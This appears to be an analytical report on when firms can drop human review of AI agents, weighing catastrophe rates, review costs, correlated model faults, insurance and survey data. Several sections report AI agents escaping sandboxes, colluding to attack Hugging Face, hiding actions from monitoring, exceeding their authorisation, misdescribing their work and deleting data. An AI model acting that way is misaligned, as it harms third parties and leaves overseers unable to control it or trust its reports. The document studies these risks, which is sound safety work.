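Learning the true rate may be worth a lot of money. If the database firm could find out which of its two values was correct, there would be a 90% chance that it could drop review and save a net $6.92 per run. The information is therefore worth $6.23 per run on average, or about $62,000 a day at 10,000 runs a day.

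The tests may also be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. An estimate is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed. They apply this reasoning to the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a firm estimates from its tests that *c* is 1 in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the test tasks left out a dangerous situation and that *c* is really 1 in 1,000. The average value of *c* is then about 1 in 20,000, so review is still worth its cost.

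Averaging over possible failure rates can also understate the risk. If the higher rate is the true one, it applies to every run, and the firm may not be able to afford the total loss.

### "Three to five nines"

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a general threshold for unsupervised use. They write that "for autonomous operation in high-stakes contexts" agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. This is their reply to the objection that users might tolerate even completely unpredictable errors if an agent is right 99% of the time. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this range, and they expect each additional nine to be about as hard to achieve as the one before. They don't explain how they chose the range.

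Accuracy here means the success rate, *s*. If every catastrophic run also counts as a failure, the catastrophe rate, *c*, can't be higher than 1 − *s*, so the objection is correct that a high enough accuracy guarantees a low *c*. Even if every failure were a catastrophe, the database firm could drop review at an accuracy of about 99.996%, though 99% would be far too low.

For this firm, a 99.9% success rate is neither sufficient nor necessary for removing review. If an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time but one in ten of its failures is catastrophic, its *c* is 1 in 10,000, and review still saves $18.01 per run. An agent that succeeds only 90% of the time can work without review if its *c* is 1 in 100,000.

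Very high accuracy is also no easier to demonstrate than a low *c*. Showing that accuracy exceeds 99.996% takes about 67,500 runs without any failure, even a harmless one. The test would also have to check for side effects.

The range makes more sense as a claim about *c*. The post cites aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which limits only catastrophes. On that reading, the number of nines needed depends on how much loss a catastrophe causes. The table takes its other figures from the database example.

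| Loss from a catastrophe (*L*) | Break-even *c* | Nines of safety | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 630 | 2.8 | 1,900 |
| $200,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4.4 | 76,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 127,000 | 5.1 | 380,000 |
| $20 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 6.4 | 7.6 million |

Three to five nines of safety would be the right range for losses between about $8,000 and $790,000. The required level of safety also depends on the cost of review. If the reviewer in the database example cost $1 per run instead of $8, the firm should keep review until *c* fell below 1 in 1.8 million.

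Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents with more autonomy need to be more reliable, because nobody corrects their output before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This is true of the financial analyst, whose failures cost $100 each, but not of a database agent with a *c* of 1 in 100,000, whose ordinary failures cost $10.

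There is no agreed way to assign a numerical value to some harms, such as a severe medical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. Abbas and colleagues therefore leave these harms out of the expected-loss sum and set a maximum probability for each. A system must meet these limits before its value is compared with that of other systems, so greater benefits elsewhere can't make up for exceeding one.

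Such a limit still implies a price for a catastrophe. A firm that drops an $8 review as soon as *c* falls to 1 in 100,000 is acting as if a catastrophe costs at most about $790,000. People may agree more easily on a limit than on a price, but calculating the implied price helps check whether the limit is reasonable.

### Reviewing only some of the work

If every run carries the same risk, the firm should review either all of them or none. But risk usually varies between runs. Suppose 5% of the database agent's runs change live data, and these account for 95% of its catastrophes. Reviewing a run that changes live data saves about $343 on average, while reviewing any other run saves $1.85. After paying the reviewer, the firm gains $16.75 per run, averaged over all runs, if it reviews only the risky 5%, compared with $10.90 if it reviews everything.

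*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) selects a few stages of a long task for review to minimize expected loss plus the cost of oversight. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of sending some of an agent's decisions to a person, but its formula applies the same penalty to every error the agent makes on its own. To reflect the risk of catastrophes, the penalty would have to be much larger for a wrong deletion than for a badly formatted report.

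Selective review works only if the firm can recognize the risky runs beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues note that of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same recognizable kind of task while the other fails unpredictably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At $8 per review, the average cost of review would be $3.14 per run for the first system and $2.37 for the second.

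Partial review can also make sense if unreviewed errors lead to further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost per action as

*T*(*a*) = *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share of actions without review, *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the cheapest choice is to review everything when *h* exceeds *r* and nothing when it doesn't. If *h* is 30% of *r* and *β* is 1.5, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. This is a conceptual model, and its authors didn't estimate *β* from data.

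*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm may leave steps unreviewed even when an AI is bad at them. In the paper's model, an AI carries out several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result, and the AI starts again if the result is wrong. In one example, the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time on three successive steps. Having a person do the middle step takes less time than having the AI do it and reviewing its output. Yet letting the AI do all three steps and checking once at the end takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if a person does the first two steps.

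For a failed attempt, the model includes the time spent on another attempt but no loss from a catastrophe. In this example, the AI succeeds in about 26% of attempts, so it needs 3.9 attempts on average, and each one could do irreversible harm. If the two unreviewed steps added an expected loss of about 5 units per attempt, that would cancel the saving.

Dropping review also creates other work. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, somebody still has to decide what the agent may do, keep records of its actions, check results afterwards and repair unintended effects. If this work costs the database firm $3 per run, dropping the $8 review saves only $5, and the break-even *c* falls to about 1 in 44,000.

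### Who bears the loss

The person who decides whether to review a run may not bear the whole loss from a catastrophe. Huang and colleagues model a worker who delegates tasks to an AI and chooses how carefully to check the results. The worker weighs their own benefits, losses and effort, which may differ from their employer's. Suppose an engineer would lose the equivalent of $5,000 if the database agent caused a catastrophe, while the firm would lose $200,000. Checking a run takes $8 worth of the engineer's effort and saves, on average, $1.35 for the engineer and $18.90 for the firm. A self-interested engineer would therefore skip the check, even though the firm would benefit from it.

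In this model, a small change in the worker's skill at checking or in the AI's quality can make the worker switch abruptly from checking results to accepting them unread. A better AI can therefore leave the employer worse off, even if the worker behaves rationally. The model assigns the same loss to every failure. Adding a much larger loss for catastrophes would worsen the conflict between the worker's and the employer's interests if the employer bore most of that loss.

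Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a similar conflict between firms and everyone else in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that a firm can rationally deploy agents without checking their work when others bear part of the risk. If the database firm would pay only 20% of the $200,000 loss and its customers the rest, review would save the firm $4.50 per run, which is less than the reviewer costs. The firm would drop the reviewer, even though review saves the firm and its customers a combined $18.90 per run.

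Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to grow. In their theoretical model, automation gets cheaper as computing power increases, but the cost of checking depends on experienced people and on how long errors take to appear. Automation also removes the junior work that gives people this experience, so *k* may rise. Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules that make firms bear the risks they create. If the database firm had to pay for its customers' losses as well as its own, it would again have a reason to keep the $8 reviewer.

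## Losses that the average understates

A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $200,000 and a 1 in a million chance of losing $20 million each add $20 to the expected loss per run. But a firm that can pay for the smaller loss out of a year's earnings may not survive the larger one.

### Ruin

Suppose the database firm has $3 million in reserve and starts 10,000 runs a year, which earn it $440,000 before subtracting losses from catastrophes. It can keep its customers' data in many separate databases or in one shared database. With the shared database, catastrophes are a hundred times rarer, but each costs a hundred times as much.

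| | Separate databases | Shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-action rate (*c*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Loss from a catastrophe (*L*) | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Expected loss per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of bankruptcy within ten years | Practically zero | 9.5% |

With separate databases, the firm has about one catastrophe a year and earns enough to pay for it. With the shared database, it will probably have none in ten years, but a single one would bankrupt it. The average offsets that loss with profits from later years, which the firm would not earn if it went bankrupt.

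This can change the decision about human review. If review costs $25 per run and prevents 90% of losses, it saves an average of $18.90 per run, so dropping it would lower the expected total cost. But with the shared database, review would also cut the ten-year chance of bankruptcy from 9.5% to about 1%. The owners might reasonably pay the extra $6.10 per run for that.

### Heavy tails

The firm may also not know how much a catastrophe would cost. Pan and colleagues write that severity is commonly heavy-tailed in agentic AI, meaning that most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, though they give no data. For example, catastrophes might become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in the loss.

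| Loss | Share of catastrophes | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | $9,000 |
| $100,000 | 9% | $9,000 |
| $1 million | 0.9% | $9,000 |
| $10 million | 0.09% | $9,000 |
| $100 million | 0.009% | $9,000 |

Each row adds the same amount to the average loss, so the average depends on the largest possible loss. It is about $45,000 if no loss can exceed $100 million, and infinite if there is no maximum.

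After 20 such catastrophes, a firm has an 82% chance of never having lost more than $100,000 in one. In that case, its recorded losses would average about $18,000. If the next catastrophe cost $10 million, the average would rise to nearly $500,000.

Banks and insurers often measure large losses with conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1%. For the database firm, this average is about $890,000 with separate databases and $20 million with the shared one. A simpler measure, value at risk, is the loss that a firm exceeds in no more than 1% of years. With the shared database, value at risk is zero, because slightly more than 99% of years pass without a catastrophe.

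Conditional value at risk measures the severe losses that the average understates, but it is harder to estimate because a record of 20 catastrophes will usually contain none of the worst 1%.

### Shared faults

Copies of one model share its faults, so many firms can suffer losses in the same year. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that costs $200,000. Together they lose an average of $2 million a year, whether or not the catastrophes are independent. If they are independent, the firms' total losses exceed $5 million in fewer than one year in 50,000. If one fault in the model causes them all, the firms lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other.

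Experiments suggest that copies of an agent tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands its work to the other. When both agents used the same small model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one did. With that overlap, two agents that each fail in 10% of tasks would both fail in about 9.5% of them, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

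Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent can inherit the first one's mistake. But giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap, so faults shared by the models probably contribute too. Using a model from a different company did not reduce it further. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, as were larger models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that even different models often share training data and training methods. Counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

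Adding more copies hardly helps. For *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.7 between copies of a small model answering factual questions. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more copies could not raise that number above 1.43. Copies of different models had a correlation of 0.4, so ten of them were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

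Training a model towards answers that people prefer increased the correlation, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one controlled comparison. Begin and colleagues caution that their questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for destructive actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on a shared message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in.

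If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 runs would be 3.5% of the total. That percentage would be a poor forecast for another evaluation of the same size, because the 700 runs were part of one event. The next evaluation might produce no such runs or several hundred.

The incident doesn't isolate the effect of shared faults, because the agents were in contact and could influence one another, so agents with different faults might also have joined. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) names an unreleased internal model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure shared faults alone, researchers would have to put isolated copies in the same situation and count how many attempted the same thing. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary work, because many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and, according to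 OpenAI, they were operating under reduced safeguards.

### Harm to outsiders

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach also reached other companies' environments, and that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warning signs. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

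Liability gives a deployer a financial reason to prevent such harm, but only up to the value of what the deployer owns. If the database firm is a limited company and loses $20 million of its customers' data, its owners lose their $3 million reserve and the customers bear the rest. The shared database then costs the owners an average of $30,000 a year, while separate databases cost them $200,000. Bankruptcy would also end their future profits, but these would have to be worth more than $17 million to make separate databases the cheaper choice. The owners may therefore prefer the shared database, even though it could bankrupt the firm.

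### A ceiling on the probability

Some industries limit the probability of a catastrophe regardless of the benefit. In aviation, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration applies this limit to each type of failure, such as a complete loss of flight controls, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. It allows higher rates for less severe failures.

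Factories and chemical plants use safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which applies to a single protective function, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 gives the limits in two units. The middle column of the table applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and the last column applies to those it needs more often or continuously.

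| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, without a unit. This is the lower end of the SIL 4 range for functions that a plant rarely needs.

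The closest equivalent of a protective function for agents is a barrier, such as Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's real cases, so it would not reach even SIL 1 by the middle column. A firm whose agents attempt several destructive actions a day would have to use the last column, where SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

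Aviation's ceiling is even harder to apply. For half-hour runs, it would permit one catastrophe in 2 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 6 billion runs without a catastrophe, or about 340 years with 1,000 running at once. Besides testing, aircraft manufacturers list the ways a system can fail and calculate the probability of each from the failure rates of the system's parts, but nobody can yet list an agent's possible failures so completely.

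A firm can still set a ceiling on *c* that suits its finances. To keep its ten-year chance of bankruptcy below 1%, the firm with the shared database needs a *c* below 1 in 10 million, and demonstrating that would take 30 million clean runs. It could instead divide the database so that no single accident costs more than its reserve. It would then have to show only that one accident can't affect several databases.

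The firm should set its ceiling per year, because a ceiling per run allows more catastrophes as the firm starts more runs.

A strict ceiling can also do harm. A hospital, for example, might reject an agent because it causes one death a year, even though it prevents ten. A ceiling is easier to justify when no later benefit can make up for the loss, as with bankruptcy, or when the loss falls on people who don't share the benefit. In the hospital example, patients receive both the benefit and the harm.

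### What insurers cover

Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous loss into a regular expense, but many policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. The table shows how insurers treated AI losses in 2025 and 2026.

| Policy | Treatment of AI losses |
|---|---|
| General liability | Optional standard exclusions for generative AI |
| Professional and directors' liability | Some exclusions for any use of AI |
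| Cyber | Mostly clearer wording or explicit cover, sometimes with a low limit |
| Specialist AI insurance | Cover for model errors and, from 2027, for agents that exceed their authority |

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking American state regulators for permission to use the general liability exclusions for AI, which apply to injury, property damage and harm from advertising. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have also sought permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

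Cyber insurance is the most natural cover for deleted data, but it usually requires a security event, such as an intrusion. At PocketOS, an agent used a valid token to delete a database. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that such a deletion may not count as an insured event. It adds that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

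New insurance policies address this gap. The insurer Cowbell plans to start selling one to small and medium-sized American businesses in January 2027. It would cover agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Insurers have little data for pricing AI risk. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) attributes the difficulty of pricing to a short claims history and to developers' own uncertainty about what their models can do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which tests agents, found that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure was in conventional policies that don't mention AI, and that this risk was "largely unpriced". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*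 (2026) notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Tests can partly replace claims data. The specialist insurer Armilla tests models before agreeing to cover them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). AIUC puts an agent through about 5,000 difficult situations, as TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* describes. If these were ordinary runs and none ended in catastrophe, *c* could still be as high as 1 in 1,700. At $200,000 per catastrophe, the expected loss would be up to $120 per run, more than the $50 the database firm earns from a success. The true rate in ordinary work may be far lower, because difficult situations are rarer there.

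Shared faults are a bigger problem for insurers than large single losses. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in one widely used model. An insurer of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example needs $2,000 a year from each to cover the average loss, but it must have $200 million available if all the catastrophes can happen at once. If keeping that money available costs 5% a year, the annual premium rises to $12,000 per firm. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events, which would leave firms uninsured in the year when most of them needed cover.

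### The comparison with people

People also delete databases by mistake, so an agent that occasionally does so may still be an improvement. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, permissions and barriers, and count the losses above a set size that each causes per completed task.

A firm comparing an agent with an engineer would also have to consider how much work each does. If the agent causes half as many catastrophes per task, but its low cost leads the firm to give it ten times as many tasks, the firm will have five times as many catastrophes. Whether this is acceptable depends on the value of the extra work.

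The average rate also doesn't show how widely a mistake is repeated. A thousand copies of an agent might make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand engineers are unlikely to do. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* contrasts an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with an AI system that repeats a mistake across a firm's whole customer base. But a developer can also correct every copy at once, while engineers have to learn from their mistakes separately.

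The available figures don't allow a fair comparison between AI agents and people. According to a Claims Journal headline from July 2026, humans, not AI, were still a cause of most cyber losses in the first half of the year. But people still do most of the work, and cyber losses include much more than accidental deletions. Road safety researchers can compare autonomous cars with human drivers because they know how many people die per mile driven. There seems to be no published figure for how often engineers destroy data per task.

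Researchers could measure part of this rate by giving engineers the 96 rebuilt incidents from *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, in which agents repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. If engineers made the same mistakes in 10% of attempts and an agent in 25%, about 100 attempts by each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The engineers would have to be unaware of the hazards beforehand. The collection would also need accidents that people caused, because using only incidents in which agents failed is likely to make agents look worse than engineers.

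Even if an agent were as careful as an engineer, that alone would not justify removing human review, because many firms require a second person to approve an engineer's changes to a live system.

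## What has held back unsupervised use in practice

Few of the people who decide how freely an agent may act know how often it fails at tasks or takes catastrophic actions. Developers decide whether to release the model, firms decide whether to connect it to live systems, and users decide whether to switch off approval prompts. Users seem to stay involved in an agent's work largely because of ordinary task failures. Destructive and unauthorized actions have influenced developers, and probably firms, more than task failures have. Users who switch off approval prompts mostly seem to want fewer interruptions, regardless of the failure rates.

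### Why users stay involved

In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, raised in 26.7% of interviews. Jobs and the economy came up in 22.3%, and the loss of human autonomy, which includes AI making decisions without oversight, came up in 21.9%.

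These answers are only indirect evidence about agents. The interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with people's hopes or values, not why they wouldn't let an agent work unsupervised. Anthropic's "unreliability" category covers invented facts, fake citations and the effort of checking, and none of the 13 main categories is specifically about destructive actions. The percentage also depends on how a model sorted the answers. When the model searched entire interviews for people who said that unreliability led to bad decisions, the share was 37%.

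Most of that 37% had experienced the problem themselves, so common failures were more likely to be reported than rare ones. Suppose a user has run an agent 500 times, and the agent has a success rate of 90% and a catastrophic-action rate of 1 in 10,000. The user has seen about 50 failures but has only a 5% chance of having seen a catastrophe. At the database firm's costs, catastrophes would still account for most of the expected loss.

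Records of actual use also show that agents often need help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to judge whether users got what they wanted. When users had at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 28% to 33% of sessions ended in "verified success", which required hard evidence such as passing tests, and 91% or more achieved at least part of the goal. For novices, the figures were 15% and 77%. Some sessions succeed without leaving hard evidence, so the true success rate lies between the strict and lenient figures.

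Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in these sessions. The study excluded sessions without a user present, so it can't show how often agents succeed at work people already delegate completely.

People seem to intervene less as agents get better at their tasks. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with task failures keeping people involved, although the staff were also gaining experience with the tool.

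### What firms report

Survey results differ on how much freedom firms give their agents. A November 2026 PYMNTS study found that 89% of large American firms use agents, but only 20% would let them complete tasks, even with approval. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey from August, in which 56% of firms with autonomous agents let automated tests alone approve some changes to live systems, or were preparing to do so within a year.

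The two surveys asked different firms different questions. VentureBeat's figure excludes firms without autonomous agents and includes plans that firms may not carry out. It could also count a firm that lets an agent correct spelling on its website the same as one that lets an agent alter its customer database.

In the PYMNTS study, 78% of firms would limit agents to reading company directories. Read-only access prevents deletions but not wrong answers, so these firms seem more worried about the damage an agent might do than about whether it will succeed. Deloitte found a similar pattern in a survey of 501 American business leaders. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), only 15% had deployed coordinated agents at scale, and many of those used them for low-risk, low-return work.

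The reasons firms give are harder to assign to one failure rate. The table combines Deloitte's results with those of a survey by Riverbed, a company that sells IT monitoring software. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describes the Riverbed survey. The last column is an interpretation and was not part of either survey.

| Obstacle | Survey | Share | Failure it most resembles |
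|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of a unified data foundation | Deloitte | 72% | Task failure |
| Inability to trust and govern agents | Deloitte | 70% | Either |
| Cost and complexity of integration | Deloitte | 67% | Neither |
| Security and compliance | Riverbed | 55% | Severe action |
| Disruption | Riverbed | 45% | Severe action |
| Distrust of AI decisions | Riverbed | 39% | Either |

Deloitte and Riverbed both sell services to firms struggling with such obstacles, so they have an interest in finding them. The respondents may also be guessing, because a manager can select "inability to trust" without ever having measured an agent's failure rates.

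Changes over time may be more informative than any single percentage. VentureBeat's figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Sol's file deletions and the attack on Hugging Face both became public in July, so fear of severe actions may explain the drop. Plumb instead emphasizes gaps in the systems that firms use to judge agents' reliability. Different firms may also have answered each survey. If each survey had 50 respondents, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, but with 200 respondents each, it almost never would.

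Competition pushes firms toward unsupervised use. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, 87% wanted better controls, and 87% wanted faster approval so that they could stay competitive. If both 87% figures cover all respondents, at least 74% wanted both. Many firms are therefore giving agents more freedom while doubting their own controls, rather than waiting for a measured failure rate to fall.

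### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in describing what it had done.

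OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI would have had good reason to release the model if it had considered only the task-success rate. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and overcoming "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete.

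OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a developer holding back a more capable agent because of overreach. It doesn't show that OpenAI had measured a high rate of catastrophic actions, since many unauthorized actions do little harm. It is also unclear how much overreach OpenAI will accept. In July it released GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its own tests showed that Sol exceeded users' intent more often than its predecessor. Astra may have been much worse than Sol, or OpenAI may have raised its standards after the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell because they don't have comparable rates for the two models.

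OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model at multistep professional work for a fraction of the cost. The article doesn't give a figure for how often GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds its scope. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but the benchmark result can't show this because it measures task success, *s*.

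Withholding a model costs a developer revenue, so the decision to do so is more credible evidence of concern than a general statement about safety. Reassuring statements deserve more caution. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it publicized the model's perfect score in the staged test of whether it stays within an authorized target. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

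### Pauses in training

Severe incidents have also interrupted developers' own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

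OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI had meant to keep offline during training found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

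Contacting a chatbot showed that a barrier had failed, even though the contact itself was not catastrophic. A developer can decide to respond after a single such event without knowing how often they occur. The response was also far too slow to stop damage that happens as quickly as the deletion at PocketOS.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These measures lower *b*, the chance that a destructive attempt gets past the barriers, but they aren't evidence that the models attempt fewer unauthorized actions.

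Outsiders also had not confirmed that all the barriers worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

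### Switching off approvals

Many users gave agents full access while the developers were still warning about the risks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and must ask before it edits anything outside the folder where the user is working. These defaults would have prevented Sol from deleting users' home folders without approval, unless the users had opened the whole home folder as the working folder.

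Users also had an alternative to constant prompts. OpenAI had introduced Auto-review in April, more than two months before Sol's release, partly because people were switching to full access to avoid frequent prompts. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 10,000 actions would interrupt a user 720 times under manual approval but only three times with Auto-review. At 30 seconds per interruption, that is six hours compared with 90 seconds.

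It can be reasonable to stop approving actions by hand. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, the six hours of approvals cost $360, or $1.80 for each of 200 runs of 50 actions. A user who stands to lose $5,000 would be better off without the prompts if *c* is below about 1 in 2,800, even if reading them would prevent every loss. But this doesn't explain why anyone would choose full access over Auto-review, which saves nearly as much time. Some users may not have known about Auto-review, and others may have turned on full access by accident.

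Techzine reported that after the deletions, OpenAI promised to steer users towards safer permission settings. It did not remove full access. OpenAI made this promise and the fixes to Codex in response to a handful of severe losses rather than a measured failure rate.

Anthropic changed its defaults so that more actions run without human approval. On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers who hadn't chosen another default. In late October, it began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps. Its main argument was that the automatic reviewer catches more dangerous commands than people do. It also reported that business users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it.

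Part of Anthropic's evidence came from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison could mislead if the systems flag the two kinds of session at different rates. If they flagged one in 1,000 manually approved sessions and one in 400 auto mode sessions, the overall rates of flagged harm would be almost equal, at 63 and 60 per million sessions.

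Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic compared auto mode with people who often click through prompts, a much easier standard to meet than a maximum acceptable *c*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.
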